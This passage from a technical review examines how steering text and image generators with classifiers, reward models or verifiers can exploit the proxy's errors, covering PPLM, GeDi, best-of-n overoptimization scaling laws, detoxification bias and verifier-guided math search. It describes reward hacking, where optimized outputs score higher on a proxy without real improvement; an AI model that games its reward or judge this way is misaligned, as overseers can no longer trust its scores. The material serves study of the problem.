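PPLM steers GPT-2 by using a small classifier's gradient to adjust the model's stored keys and values. To test it on sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues generated 90 texts per method, half meant to be positive and half negative, from openings such as "The potato" and "The lake". Nine professional annotators compared the texts in pairs for sentiment and rated each one's fluency from 1 to 5. A second classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, also scored the sentiment.

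| Method | Wanted sentiment, by readers | Wanted sentiment, by second classifier | Fluency, by readers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Unsteered, best of 10 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Steered, one sample | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Steered, best of 10 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Steering doubled the share of texts in which readers found the wanted sentiment, so at least part of the classifier's gain was real. It also lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Combining steering with selection worked best for sentiment and recovered two thirds of the lost fluency. That recovery may come more from PPLM's filter against repetitive samples than from the classifier.

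If we treat the 90 texts as independent, the loss from steering alone is about 4.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The quarter-point loss that remains after selection is only about 1.6 standard errors, so its size is uncertain.

Nearly all the benefit of steering alone came from the positive texts. Readers found the wanted sentiment in 3.7% of positive texts without steering and 41.5% with it. For negative texts, the share rose only from 34.8% to 37.8%, although fluency fell about as much as it did for positive texts.

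Selection alone did slightly better than steering alone, with no loss of fluency. But the classifier was mediocre at choosing among the candidates. About a third of single unsteered texts passed as negative, so ten independent draws should include at least one negative text about 99% of the time. The classifier's pick passed only 55% of the time. Some openings may hardly ever lead to negative text, which would explain part of the difference.

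The readers' percentages are relative, because a text's chance of getting credit depends on the text it is compared with. They match a count of 270 pairwise comparisons per method (52 of 270 is 19.3%). Steering with selection scored 73.7% against the other versions of GPT-2, but 61.1% against weighted decoding (a simpler method that only reweights the next word) and 84.4% against a third rival.

That third rival was a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had retrained for positive writing, using reinforcement learning and human judgements. The second classifier labelled 77.8% of its texts positive, but readers judged them positive in only 13.3% of comparisons. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model had learned to exploit classifiers. The classifier had to call every text positive or negative, so on neutral text its label would match the intended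 sentiment about half the time, as it did for unsteered GPT-2. Readers could answer "neither", and they always saw the text beside one of PPLM's selected texts.

The comparison also covers only 45 texts, and the appendix gives the readers' figure as 26.7%, which is double. The lower figure may come from averaging over both sentiments when the model produced only positive text. By either figure, readers rated this model's texts much lower than the classifier did, but the size of the gap is weak evidence about exploitation.

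### Topics and clickbait

PPLM's topic control used lists of words instead of a trained classifier, and it achieved a larger gain in control with a smaller loss of fluency. Readers found 11.1% of unsteered texts on topic, 15.8% after selection alone, 46.9% after steering alone and 51.7% after both. Fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 with steering alone and to 3.52 with both. With both, the share of texts on topic ranged from 27% for the military to 69% for politics.

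Dathathri and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise clickbait, but steering with it alone damaged the text without making it more like clickbait. Readers judged 36.3% of unsteered texts to be clickbait and 33.3% of steered ones, while fluency dropped from 3.46 to 2.85. We would need the classifier's own scores for the steered texts to know whether it had wrongly scored them as clickbait. Adding selection raised the share judged to be clickbait to 60.7%, so the classifier did carry some information about the attribute.

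### GeDi's ratings

GeDi, which steers with a small language model that scores every possible next token, did better. Krause and colleagues had it continue passages from 50 books in a positive or negative tone, and asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 how positive each text was and how much it resembled a book. They tried two guide models fine-tuned on film reviews, one trained only to generate reviews with a given label and the other also trained as a classifier.

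| Method | Positivity, steered positive | Book-like | Positivity, steered negative | Book-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 3.53 | 4.14 | 2.62 | 3.96 |
| GeDi, guide also trained as a classifier | 3.65 | 4.19 | 1.98 | 4.02 |
| GeDi, guide trained only to write | 3.85 | 4.11 | 1.85 | 3.62 |

Unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.18 for positivity and 4.18 for resemblance to a book. The guide trained only to generate text had the largest effect on tone, but its negative texts were the least book-like. Crowdworkers thought 16% of them looked like film reviews, compared with 3% of unsteered texts. GeDi's comparison of two labels should cancel out the style of a review, but it evidently didn't do so completely for this guide.

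GeDi raised average topic relevance from 2.0 to 3.9 out of 5, while linguistic quality fell from 3.50 to 3.41 out of 4. When it steered text away from toxic language, toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, and linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44.

These results suggest that strong steering is possible with almost no loss of fluency, but the test was easy in some ways. Every method, including unsteered GPT-2, always chose the most probable next token and used a penalty against repeating words, which suppresses repetition, one of the most common failures in steered text. Krause and colleagues also reported results at only one guidance strength, so the ratings don't show at what strength quality would begin to fall.

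### Weighted decoding in conversation

See and colleagues did vary the strength. Their chatbot chose each word by adding a bonus to its log-probability:

score(word) = log p(word) + w · f(word)

Here f is a simple property of the word, such as its rarity, and the method uses no trained classifier. Adding w · f to the log-probability multiplies the probability by exp(w · f), as in reward-guided decoding.

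In one example, the user mentioned studying law. Without a bonus for rare words, the chatbot answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With the bonus weighted at w = −5, which favours common words, its whole reply was "Oh". At w = 3, it answered as it had without the bonus and also asked how long the user had been studying. At w = 7, it claimed to have "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at w = 10 it produced fragments of several languages.

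More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version of the bot and rated it. They found it most engaging at w = 4, where its words were about as rare as those of real people, and less engaging at either extreme. Even at w = 4, the bot was somewhat less fluent and made less sense. In side-by-side comparisons of how interesting the conversations were, w = 6 won 84% of the time and w = 4 won 76%. People who judge only the steered attribute can therefore prefer stronger steering than people who judge the whole conversation.

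Another bonus rewarded words related in meaning to the user's last message. See and colleagues read 100 replies and judged that the bonus, at w = 5, made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. But crowdworkers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener with the bonus than without it, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4. The relatedness score rose but the crowdworkers' listening rating did not, which meets the definition of exploitation. It would not meet the definition if See and colleagues' own judgment were used instead. They thought the crowdworkers had less patience with slightly nonsensical replies.

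Words such as "how" and "what" are only a rough sign of a question. A positive bonus on these words could therefore produce "What???????", and a negative one could block a statement about learning how to knit.

PPLM gave a better result in conversation. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) used it to steer DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit discussions, towards six styles and topics. The steering classifiers detected the wanted attribute in 73% of replies, while separately trained classifiers detected it in 50%. The gap is large, but the two sets of classifiers may also disagree about ordinary replies. Langevin and colleagues raised the same objection about molecules.

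Human raters found the intended attribute significantly more often in PPLM's replies than in those of unsteered DialoGPT or weighted decoding, and rated all three about equally humanlike. So the steering classifiers' scores probably exaggerated a real gain. The human test used only one moderate setting. Madotto and colleagues also varied the step size and the number of updates, and found that replies lost fluency once both passed a certain point.

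### What degenerate text looks like

Dathathri and colleagues show the decline most clearly. They steered a text beginning "The potato" towards science at nine strengths, with everything else unchanged. At the lowest strengths, GPT-2 wrote about vitamins and cultivation. At 0.01, the usual strength, it wrote about researchers from Johns Hopkins University and their findings on toxic potatoes. At 0.04, the text was still grammatical but included the claim that the potato has "a structure called an electron spin resonance". At 0.05, the text ran for about a sentence before repeating the word "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began after seven words.

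The text therefore stopped making sense while it was still fluent. A word list scores the text generated at the 0.04 setting as successful science writing, and a reader asked only about topic and grammar might agree. At higher settings the text repeats itself because the score measures the probability of the listed words without accounting for whether they have already appeared. Dathathri and colleagues saw this repetition mainly when the step size was too large.

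Other scores lead to other kinds of bad text. The bonus for related words turned a reply about coffee into a list of drinks. In Madotto and colleagues' tests, replies steered towards a negative tone relied on a few words such as "horrible" and "worst". Weighted decoding produced made-up words, as in one reply that included "the word ecoreneive actually refers to being ecoreneous".

### Where perplexity misleads

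Because ratings are expensive, most studies use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_n | x₁…x_{n−1})])

where the probabilities come from a language model that took no part in writing the text.

Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity. Suppose a text opens with ten ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/40, and then repeats one word ninety times, each with a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is about 1.6, compared with 40 for ordinary prose at 1/40 per token. Something like this happened when Yang and Klein tested a fixed bonus for listed words.

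PPLM's sentiment test shows that perplexity can fail to track fluency even without such a collapse. Steering alone barely changed perplexity, from 42.1 to 41.8, but readers' fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Selecting the best of ten steered samples raised perplexity to 46.6, the highest of the four methods, yet readers found those texts more fluent than the single steered samples.

Text can also have high perplexity without reading badly. The retrained model that wrote positive text had an average perplexity of 217, five times that of plain GPT-2, yet readers gave its text 3.31 for fluency. A few extreme texts may have raised the average perplexity, since its standard deviation was 176.

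*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* describes a language model that first plans the next passage as a list of 768 numbers, then writes from that plan. A small classifier steers the plan but doesn't directly affect the choice of words. The paper plots control against perplexity, a measure of fluency, over a range of guidance strengths. The model had a better trade-off than DExperts, an older method that steers with specially fine-tuned language models, both for producing negative sentiment and for reducing toxicity. When steered strongly toward negative sentiment, it produced almost no positive text, and its perplexity was lower than GPT-2 Large's.

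The result is encouraging, and the number of different three-word sequences stayed high, which suggests the text wasn't simply repetitive. But the control scores came from classifiers and the fluency scores from another language model, with no human ratings of either. Given how PPLM's perplexity behaved, a flat curve is weak evidence that readers would see no loss of fluency.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) suggest that part of the loss in fluency comes from steering at the wrong time. They worked with diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text in parallel over many steps, and steered by changing selected internal features of the model instead of following a classifier. Steering with the same strength at every step raised perplexity and reduced variety. In one model, the features for topic reached half their final strength after 2%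 of the steps, and those for sentiment only after 23%. Steering the topic long after the 2% point disturbs the text for little gain. When they concentrated the steering on the steps where each attribute was forming, they got the same control with less loss of quality.

### What low toxicity scores hid

In an early test of steering against toxic language, Dathathri and colleagues started GPT-2 with strings that other researchers had optimized to provoke racist text. Four volunteers judged 63.6% of the unsteered continuations toxic, compared with 4.6% of those steered with PPLM. The effect was smaller and less consistent with ordinary openings that name an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4% for two groups, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

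Welbl and colleagues tested three ways to reduce toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters: PPLM, removing toxic documents from the training data, and a filter that drew up to four texts and kept one that a toxicity classifier rated harmless. They then used Perspective to score 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. The chance that at least one would count as toxic was 44% for the original model, 25% with PPLM, and 1% with all three methods together.

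Readers' average toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with Perspective's scores, so the methods had not merely exploited the classifier. The share of texts readers found comprehensible, grammatical or consistent with the prompt also changed little, by at most four percentage points. But readers could answer these questions only with "yes", "somewhat" or "no", so the ratings might miss a loss that a five-point scale would show.

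But the scores became less informative as they fell. After strong detoxification, readers found most of the texts that Perspective still rated above 0.75 to be harmless. This can happen even when a classifier is fairly accurate at first. Suppose that 100 texts score above 0.75, of which 80 are toxic and 20 harmless, and that steering removes 95% of the toxic texts but only 20% of the harmless ones. Then 4 toxic and 16 harmless texts remain, so four out of five texts still rated above 0.75 are harmless.

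Many of the false alarms mentioned minorities. With the strictest filter on the training data, 30.2% of the texts that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would partly mean removing such texts, and Welbl and colleagues doubted that readers would find the output any less toxic.

A similar bias appeared with prompts in African-American English. The original model's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective, was 72% after these prompts and 59% after tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. Human ratings of the continuations were almost the same for both groups, at 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each group had only 100 texts, so the ratings could have missed a small difference.

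Steering with a biased classifier passes the bias on to the generator. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how well steered versions of GPT-2 could predict harmless tweets. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on tweets in white-aligned English and multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities. GeDi's bias grew with its guidance strength. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English without guidance, and almost 400 times as high with strong guidance.

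They traced this to the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. A generator steered by a classifier trained on these labels can lower its toxicity score by avoiding the dialect or any mention of the groups, so part of the apparent gain in safety comes from avoiding harmless text.

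Xu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 tweet openings, each with one continuation from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. The detoxified versions' text was less toxic. But more than 80% of annotators found the text from GeDi, one of these versions, less relevant to the opening than plain GPT-2's. They preferred GeDi for relevance half as often when the opening was in African-American English as when it was not. One of GeDi's continuations read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

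These ratings are much worse than those Krause and colleagues obtained for the same method. Raters in the two studies answered different questions, and a well-written text can still be irrelevant. Xu and colleagues also used a smaller generator, a smaller guide and openings from Twitter, which were further from the training data of both the guide and the steered model. They drew each word at random from the 50 most probable instead of always taking the top one. Their raters may also have been biased, since crowdworkers who misread a dialect as toxic may also misjudge whether a continuation fits it.

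Perplexity doesn't reliably reveal such losses either, as Welbl and colleagues proved for filters. Suppose a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model's probability for a text x is p(x) times its chance of acceptance, divided by the overall acceptance rate. That rate is at most 1, so the new probability is at least ε · p(x). For a text of n tokens, the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, can therefore rise by no more than

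−(1/n) · ln ε

A filter that rejects 99% of texts that mention women and accepts everything else would raise the loss per token by at most 0.046 on a 100-token text, which adds less than 5% to the perplexity. Yet the generator's output would contain almost no mention of women. Ratings of individual texts would not reveal this either, because each text that passed the filter could be fluent and harmless.

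## Experiments that compare the steering score with a better judge

Human ratings of steered text usually cover only one or two guidance strengths, because each extra strength means paying people to read another set of texts. To find where steering stops helping, researchers must increase the optimization in many small steps and measure quality at each one. They can afford this by replacing the human readers with a larger reward model, a strong language model or, for problems with known solutions, the correct answer. This produces one curve for the proxy score and one for the true score.

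*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) contains an early example. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a verifier with 6 billion parameters picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, with most of the benefit reached by 100, and then began to fall. The paper suggests that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier.

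### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in much more detail. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The main generator was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions.

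This design removes an ambiguity in the molecule experiments, where two classifiers disagreed and there was no reason to trust one over the other. Here the gold model is correct by definition, so every disagreement is the proxy's error.

Best-of-n is cheap to study this way because one large sample covers every smaller n. Draw N answers to a prompt and sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random subset of n answers, the i-th answer in this order is the winner with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated true score is therefore

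true score at n = Σ C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) · (gold score of answer i)

with the sum running from i = n to N.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the unsteered generator. Gao and colleagues found that the average true score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. They chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the true score well.

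After its peak, the true score can decline slowly as n grows. Suppose the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 draws. By the formula, the gain would then be 83% of its peak at 10 draws, 95% at 1,000 and 66% at 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million draws. Someone who tested only up to 1,000 draws might not notice that the true score had begun to fall.

The proxy score kept rising. Independent Gaussian errors would only have slowed the rise in the true score, so they can't by themselves explain its later decline. Gao and colleagues think these errors may account for part of the early shortfall, but they attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might go on rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Their explanation is a plausible reading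 of the two coefficients, but the fit alone doesn't establish it.

The formula applies to best-of-n. The formula for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights, has log d in place of the last d. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to reach the same proxy score, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Gao and colleagues listed GeDi-style steering among the methods still to be tested.

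Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with much weaker proxies. Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxies had 44 million. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where exploitation appeared, the true score rose and then fell as n grew.

### Larger judges and more data

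In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies allowed more optimization before the true score fell. With the generator and the number of comparisons held constant, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β, which governs the decline, shrank as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different ones. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

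Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the true quality of each answer is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. They then prove that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true score can rise by no more than

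σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits, one set by the KL divergence K and the other by the number of comparisons M. Both use the fact that the best of m Gaussian draws is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A KL divergence of K lets the sampler do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the best possible policy is to pick the best of those 2pM.

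To test the predicted effect of data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and a fixed generator with 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For proxies trained on labels without noise, the curve a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak.

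If that square-root curve is right, adding comparisons brings rapidly diminishing returns. Repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion. But for the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fits practically as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%, and under that curve the same improvement would take 150 million comparisons. The tests favour the square-root curve only for the two larger proxies.

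The theory also matches the experiment less closely than the fit suggests. It assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any others, but the test prompts and answers in the experiment were all new, so any improvement came from the proxy's ability to generalize. The formula may therefore describe the shape of the curve correctly without explaining it. The search also stopped at 8,192 answers, so a proxy whose true score was still rising at that point would have a higher peak than recorded.

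Aouad and colleagues also tested the steering formula, which Gao and colleagues had not done. They weighted each of the 8,192 answers to a prompt in proportion to exp(w · proxy score) and computed the weighted average of the gold scores. The peak depended on the amount of data in almost the same way as for best-of-n. But this method can only reweight answers already in the pool. An answer that the generator produces once in a million draws would be missing from more than 99% of such pools, however highly the proxy would have scored it. The three-text example suggested that, at high strengths, the formula is most vulnerable to answers like this.

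### Larger generators

If a stronger generator were better at finding a judge's mistakes, its true score should peak earlier or the gap between its proxy and true scores should be wider. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing two generators, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against 12-million-parameter proxies, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They repeated the reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and got similar results.

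The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. In the reinforcement learning runs, the gap between proxy and true score, which the researchers treat as a sign of how far the proxy has been exploited, was also almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger generator to over-optimize substantially faster.

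For best-of-n, the result is not very surprising. The KL divergence depends only on n, so peaks at the same divergence are at the same number of draws. The generator writes its answers without any information about the judge, so a larger generator changes only which answers are in the pool. This would lead to more exploitation if the judge misjudged the larger generator's answers more often, which apparently didn't happen in this experiment.

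Even when the gap is the same for both generators, a smaller share of the larger generator's reported improvement is real. Suppose the proxy score overstates the improvement by 0.5 for both, and the true improvement is 1.0 for the smaller generator and 0.5 for the larger. Then two thirds of the smaller generator's reported improvement is real, but only half of the larger generator's is. A given judge can add less to a generator that is already better, but the judge's errors remain.

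The evidence is thin. It covers only two generators, one five times the size of the other. The larger is the same size as the gold model, which might miss mistakes in that generator's answers. Gao and colleagues note that neither generator was capable enough to manipulate its judge deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that are. The newer experiment by Aouad and colleagues used a single generator, so it doesn't extend the comparison.

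### Reward-guided decoding judged by GPT-4

Wang and colleagues measured exploitation in ARGS, a reward-guided decoding method that scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. In this experiment, ARGS always picked the token with the highest steered probability.

They used it to steer Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. At each strength, the model answered 1,000 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 compared the steered answer with an unsteered one for 300 of these prompts, rating both on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and relevance.

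Steering at a strength of 0.5 showed no sign of exploitation. At higher strengths the average reward kept rising, but the share of steered answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. GPT-4 therefore preferred the unsteered answer in more than 60% of comparisons. If the two sets of answers were equally good, steering would score at least 50%, because ties count in its favour. With 300 prompts the standard error is just under 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

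The reward rose, so over-steering alone can't explain the result, and the reward model is at least partly at fault. The answers may also have been degenerate, since a win rate doesn't show what was wrong with them.

This reward model had 8 billion parameters, as many as the generator, but its scores may be less reliable on unfinished answers.

A smaller guide failed differently in the same study. In controlled decoding, a small network reads the generator's internal state and predicts the reward that the finished answer will receive, so the reward model serves as the better judge. This worked for Qwen3-8B, where the average reward rose from 2.76 to 3.09 on one dataset. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the reward fell rapidly with increasing guidance strength, even at low strengths. With a different reward model, the best strength raised the average reward by only 0.06, and doubling the training data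 didn't help. Wang and colleagues concluded that the small network wasn't predicting the reward properly. Without the network's predictions for the steered answers, we can't tell whether the search was exploiting its errors or its guidance was simply uninformative.

### Image search that overfits its verifier

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for starting noise that leads to a better picture. They used best-of-n, generating many pictures from random noise and keeping the one that a verifier scored highest. They tested three verifiers. One predicts how people would rate a picture's visual quality, another uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches its prompt, and the third, ImageReward, predicts people's overall preferences. A separate judge, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated each picture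 from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

The table gives the results for 200 prompts, with about 96 candidates for each picture.

| Verifier used to select | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
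| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

Selecting pictures for either their aesthetic score or their match to the prompt slightly lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". The effect was clearer on a second set of prompts, which tests whether pictures have the right colours, shapes and arrangements. There, selecting for the aesthetic score lowered five of the six scores, including the one for textures, which fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

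These results show a downside of optimizing a narrow score, but they don't show exploitation in the sense used so far. The aesthetic verifier doesn't take the prompt into account, so it can correctly give a high score to a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. Gemini's overall rating also rose with every verifier. Exploitation would mean that the pictures scored higher for beauty without looking any better, and an average over five qualities can't show whether that happened.

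Ma and colleagues use the same term for a different failure on ImageNet. They selected pictures with classifiers built on CLIP and DINO, another image network. As the search grew, the Inception Score improved, but the pictures became less varied and eventually collapsed towards a few types. The classifiers scored one picture at a time, so their scores could not reflect variety across the whole set.

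The search may have been too mild to reveal worse failures, because it only selects among the generator's own pictures. Ma and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who fine-tuned an image generator on the same kinds of score and found that extensive training could make it produce only one high-scoring type of picture.

### Mathematics problems with known answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a solution's final answer can be checked against it directly. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used such problems to compare guided search with simply sampling many solutions. Their generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, wrote solutions one step at a time. At each step, the search produced eight candidates for every solution it was keeping, and a verifier was used to select which to continue.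 They tried an outcome verifier, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process verifier, which estimates whether the steps are correct. Each verifier started as a copy of the generator, so it was the same size.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows how many percentage points the search's coverage was above or below that of independent sampling with DeepSeekMath, on problems from a competition dataset with five difficulty levels.

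| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The verifier helped with one finished solution, but with 32 it worsened results at every difficulty level, generally more on harder problems. With the outcome verifier, the harm also grew when the test problems were harder than any in the training data. The comparison favors the search, which generates eight candidates at each step for every solution it keeps.

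When a search with the outcome verifier failed, the verifier was usually the cause. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and dataset, the search had found one or more promising partial solutions at some step and the verifier rejected them all. Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as promising if the generator reached the right answer in at least one of 4 or 16 attempts to complete it. This test can miss partial solutions that are correct but hard to finish.

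The search fell behind independent sampling, but its true score didn't fall, because it still solved more problems as the number of finished solutions increased. Part of the difference comes from lost variety, which even an accurate verifier can cause. Suppose a verifier correctly gives one approach a 60% chance of success and another 40%. Continuing only with the better approach makes sense for someone who wants a single answer, but it is a poor way to ensure that at least one of 32 solutions is right.

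In another test, closer to the experiments with reward models, Yu and colleagues kept the number of surviving solutions at eight but had the verifier choose them from more candidates. This strengthens selection, as a larger n does in best-of-n. Coverage didn't improve, and in some cases it fell. At the first step, larger pools contained a promising candidate for more of the problems, but the verifier was little better at keeping one, and sometimes worse.

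High coverage is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but for most questions a user with 32 different solutions would again need a judge to choose among them.

### Errors that both judges share

A gold reward model can reveal only the proxy errors that it doesn't share. Suppose the gold score is the true quality T plus an error C, and the score of the proxy, which learned from the gold model, is T + C + E, where E is a further error. If all three are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same spread, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an average gold score of 2 and an average true quality of 1. The experiment would detect E, but half of the improvement in the gold score would also be false. People could therefore see quality decline before the gold score peaks.

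An example from Gao and colleagues shows a gold model making such a mistake. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws, best-of-n returned the standard answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, correctly placing it below the sponge. With 30,000 draws, it returned an answer describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold curve shows it as an improvement.

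Using an independently trained reward model as the judge reduces the risk that it shares the steering model's errors, but the two may disagree even without steering. Wang and colleagues had three public reward models rank ten unsteered answers to each of 300 prompts. One pair of models disagreed on 40% of comparisons between two answers and ranked the same answer first for 20% of prompts. Another pair disagreed on 31% of comparisons and ranked the same answer first for 36% of prompts. Random rankings would disagree on 50% of comparisons and share a top answer for 10% of prompts. A gap between two such models' scores after steering could therefore reflect differences in how they rate answers rather than exploitation, as with the molecule classifiers.

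GPT-4 and Gemini may have biases, for instance toward a confident tone, that a reward model could share. Checking against known answers avoids this problem, but checking only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

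## What happens when the classifier or the steering is changed

Curves of proxy and true scores show when steering fails but don't identify the cause. Changing one part of the procedure can help find it. If the failure shrinks when only the classifier improves, errors in the old classifier contributed to it. But most researchers who have made such changes were trying to generate better pictures rather than diagnose failures, and they often changed several things at once.

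### A classifier trained on attacked images

Kawar and colleagues replaced Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier with one of the same design that they trained to resist adversarial changes. They added a random amount of noise to each training image, then altered the noisy image in up to seven small steps, each chosen to lower the classifier's probability for the correct class. They stopped as soon as the classifier mislabeled the image, then trained the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. Without the early stop, attacks on very noisy images would have overwhelmed the classifier at the start of training.

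The total alteration had a length of at most 0.5, or about 0.002 per value if spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour image. If g is the gradient of the log-probability, a change of length 0.5 can lower the log-probability by about 0.5 · ‖g‖, so this training penalizes steep slopes. The fast ripple described earlier changes the log-probability by at most 0.01, so it would change the loss against a perfect attacker by at most 0.01. Kawar and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that any change to the gradients would affect the training loss. The training penalizes slopes that stay steep over a long enough distance to change the score substantially, and exploitation depends on slopes of that kind.

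FID improved from 2.97 with the ordinary classifier to 2.85 with the robust one. Precision, the measure of realism, rose from 0.78 to 0.82, and recall, the measure of variety, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Unguided pictures had an FID of 5.91, so the ordinary classifier achieved 96% of the robust one's improvement over no guidance.

These results also reflect a difference in guidance strength, because Kawar and colleagues used the best setting for each classifier, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one. An appendix compares the two classifiers at equal strengths.

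| Guidance strength | Precision, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, ordinary | Recall, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

At a strength of 0.5, the classifiers perform almost equally. At higher strengths, the robust classifier is slightly better on both measures, as one would expect if stronger guidance magnifies bad gradients.

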